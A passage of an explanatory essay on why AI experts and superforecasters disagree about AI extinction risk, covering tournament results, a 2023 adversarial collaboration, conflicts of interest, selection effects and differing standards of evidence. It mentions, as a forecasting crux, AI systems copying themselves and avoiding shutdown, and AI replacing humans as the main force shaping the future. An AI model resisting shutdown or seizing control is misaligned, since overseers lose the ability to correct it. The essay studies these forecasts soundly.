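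The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI progress may not mean they are also right about extinction. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in clean energy too, and there they were further from the truth. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts may expect more change in general, which happened to be right about AI. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

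Superforecasters have since become less sceptical that AI will advance quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts' date. Superforecasters no longer seem to expect AGI later than experts do, although the comparison is imperfect because the survey's experts were a different and broader group than the tournament's.

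People who agree on when AGI will arrive might still disagree about how dangerous it is. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent, still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

### What would change their minds?

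Some participants blamed the tournament's format for the lack of persuasion. They had argued in written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. The Forecasting Research Institute's next project, in April and May 2023, was smaller and more intensive. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 worried and 11 sceptical people spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The worried group were all experts in the field, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The table shows each group's median answers.

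| Question | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

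The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This is much better evidence than Field's survey that unfamiliarity does not fully explain the disagreement, at least among people this diligent. The worried group's median fell by five points, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussions.

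Participants also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates most, and concentrated on those that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would worry more if it did, and the others would worry less if years of progress passed without such abilities appearing. But the institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of nearly 23 points between the groups by only about 1.2 points.

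The groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. "Severe harm" in the table includes large falls in population and widespread misery as well as extinction, and the sceptics thought it almost as likely over 1,000 years as the worried group did. But the worried group thought most of the danger would come before 2100, while the sceptics thought it was spread more evenly over the millennium. If a 30 percent risk were spread perfectly evenly, only a little over 2 percent would fall before 2100. Many of these sceptics therefore saw machine intelligence as a serious problem but not an urgent one.

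The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements are about what will happen rather than about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyse arguments from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, and also found that optimistic and pessimistic guests differed about existential risk mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The method may miss some disagreements about values, because speakers often leave their values unstated and the language models had to infer them.

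People are stubborn in other debates too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, when rival scholars worked together on their disagreements, about 34 percent said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and most of the others said it was complicated. Some of those scholars could run a study to see who was right, which is harder to do in the debate about machine intelligence.

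### Do people believe what they are paid to believe?

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts by computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry, and found only small differences, which were rarely statistically significant. This is some evidence that employers don't determine people's opinions. But most of the questions were about AI's progress and use, and an engineer could forecast those accurately and still play down the danger.

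Field's survey asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, the average response was 3.6 in industry, 3.3 among academics and 1.6 among safety researchers. Company salaries alone can't easily explain why academics were much closer to industry than to safety researchers. Academics are not entirely independent, though. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites research showing that a large majority of the computer science professors studied had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. Such ties create a conflict of interest, but *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) points out that having one does not mean acting on it.

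Worried people have financial interests too. A safety researcher's job depends on others believing there is a danger. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 project, and its staff helped find the worried participants. But Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Coxon left well-paid jobs before giving their warnings. Critics can also attribute almost anything an AI company says to money, by calling a warning hype and a denial self-serving.

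### Who joins each group?

The evidence for selection is stronger. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long taken AI risk seriously. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. A reader of the results suggested that the experts willing to spend months on such an odd project were unusually open to odd conclusions. The worried group in 2023 was even more selected, since it came through referrals from Open Philanthropy and the same movement. Its median of 20 percent, four times the 5 percent in the ESPAI, is therefore a poor guide to expert opinion.

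Superforecasters are a selected group as well. Most earned the title by predicting world events unusually accurately over a year or two. In the tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that predicted no change. A contest with such questions rewards people who expect little change. That expectation is usually wise, but selecting for it would also produce a group inclined to dismiss a real break with the past.

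Once people join a group, other members can influence them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 study of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues. They observed the community and described close networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on reputation and a risk that everyone would come to think alike. An interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought the community was probably prejudiced against research from traditional universities. Superforecasters are also a small community, and they have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be conformity, but it can also be sensible to take notice when well-informed people change their minds.

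Professional pride may make it harder for people to change their minds. A commenter on the 2023 results argued that safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2 or 3 percent. This understates what superforecasters could lose, because they are known for staying calm when others make dramatic predictions. Engineers also have a reason to resist the idea that their work could kill everyone. None of these studies measured pride, so its effect on either group is a guess.

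### What counts as evidence?

The worried participants in the 2023 project gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. They reasoned, for example, that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in real systems. Field describes a similar division between engineers, who study the faults of existing systems, and people who reason about machines that do not exist yet.

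This difference may come partly from the positions people are defending. Someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while someone who expects continuity can cite the past as evidence. Pessimistic conclusions on the podcast rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.9 compared with 5.5 on average. Long arguments about the future have often been wrong, but waiting for a demonstration could be dangerous.

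Safety researchers also use evidence in their own work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 papers on AI safety and found that 94 percent relied on automated measurements. Catastrophic risks, the main public reason for the research, were almost absent from them. A sceptic might say that the central claim has never passed the field's own tests. A safety researcher could reply that nobody can yet measure a superintelligence, so researchers study the systems that exist.

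People with the same incomplete information can also give very different probabilities without either making a mistake. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. One person, when asked how confident they are of rolling a star, might count only the side they are sure of and answer one in six. Another might be asked whether a star could come up, count every side that could have one, and answer four in six.
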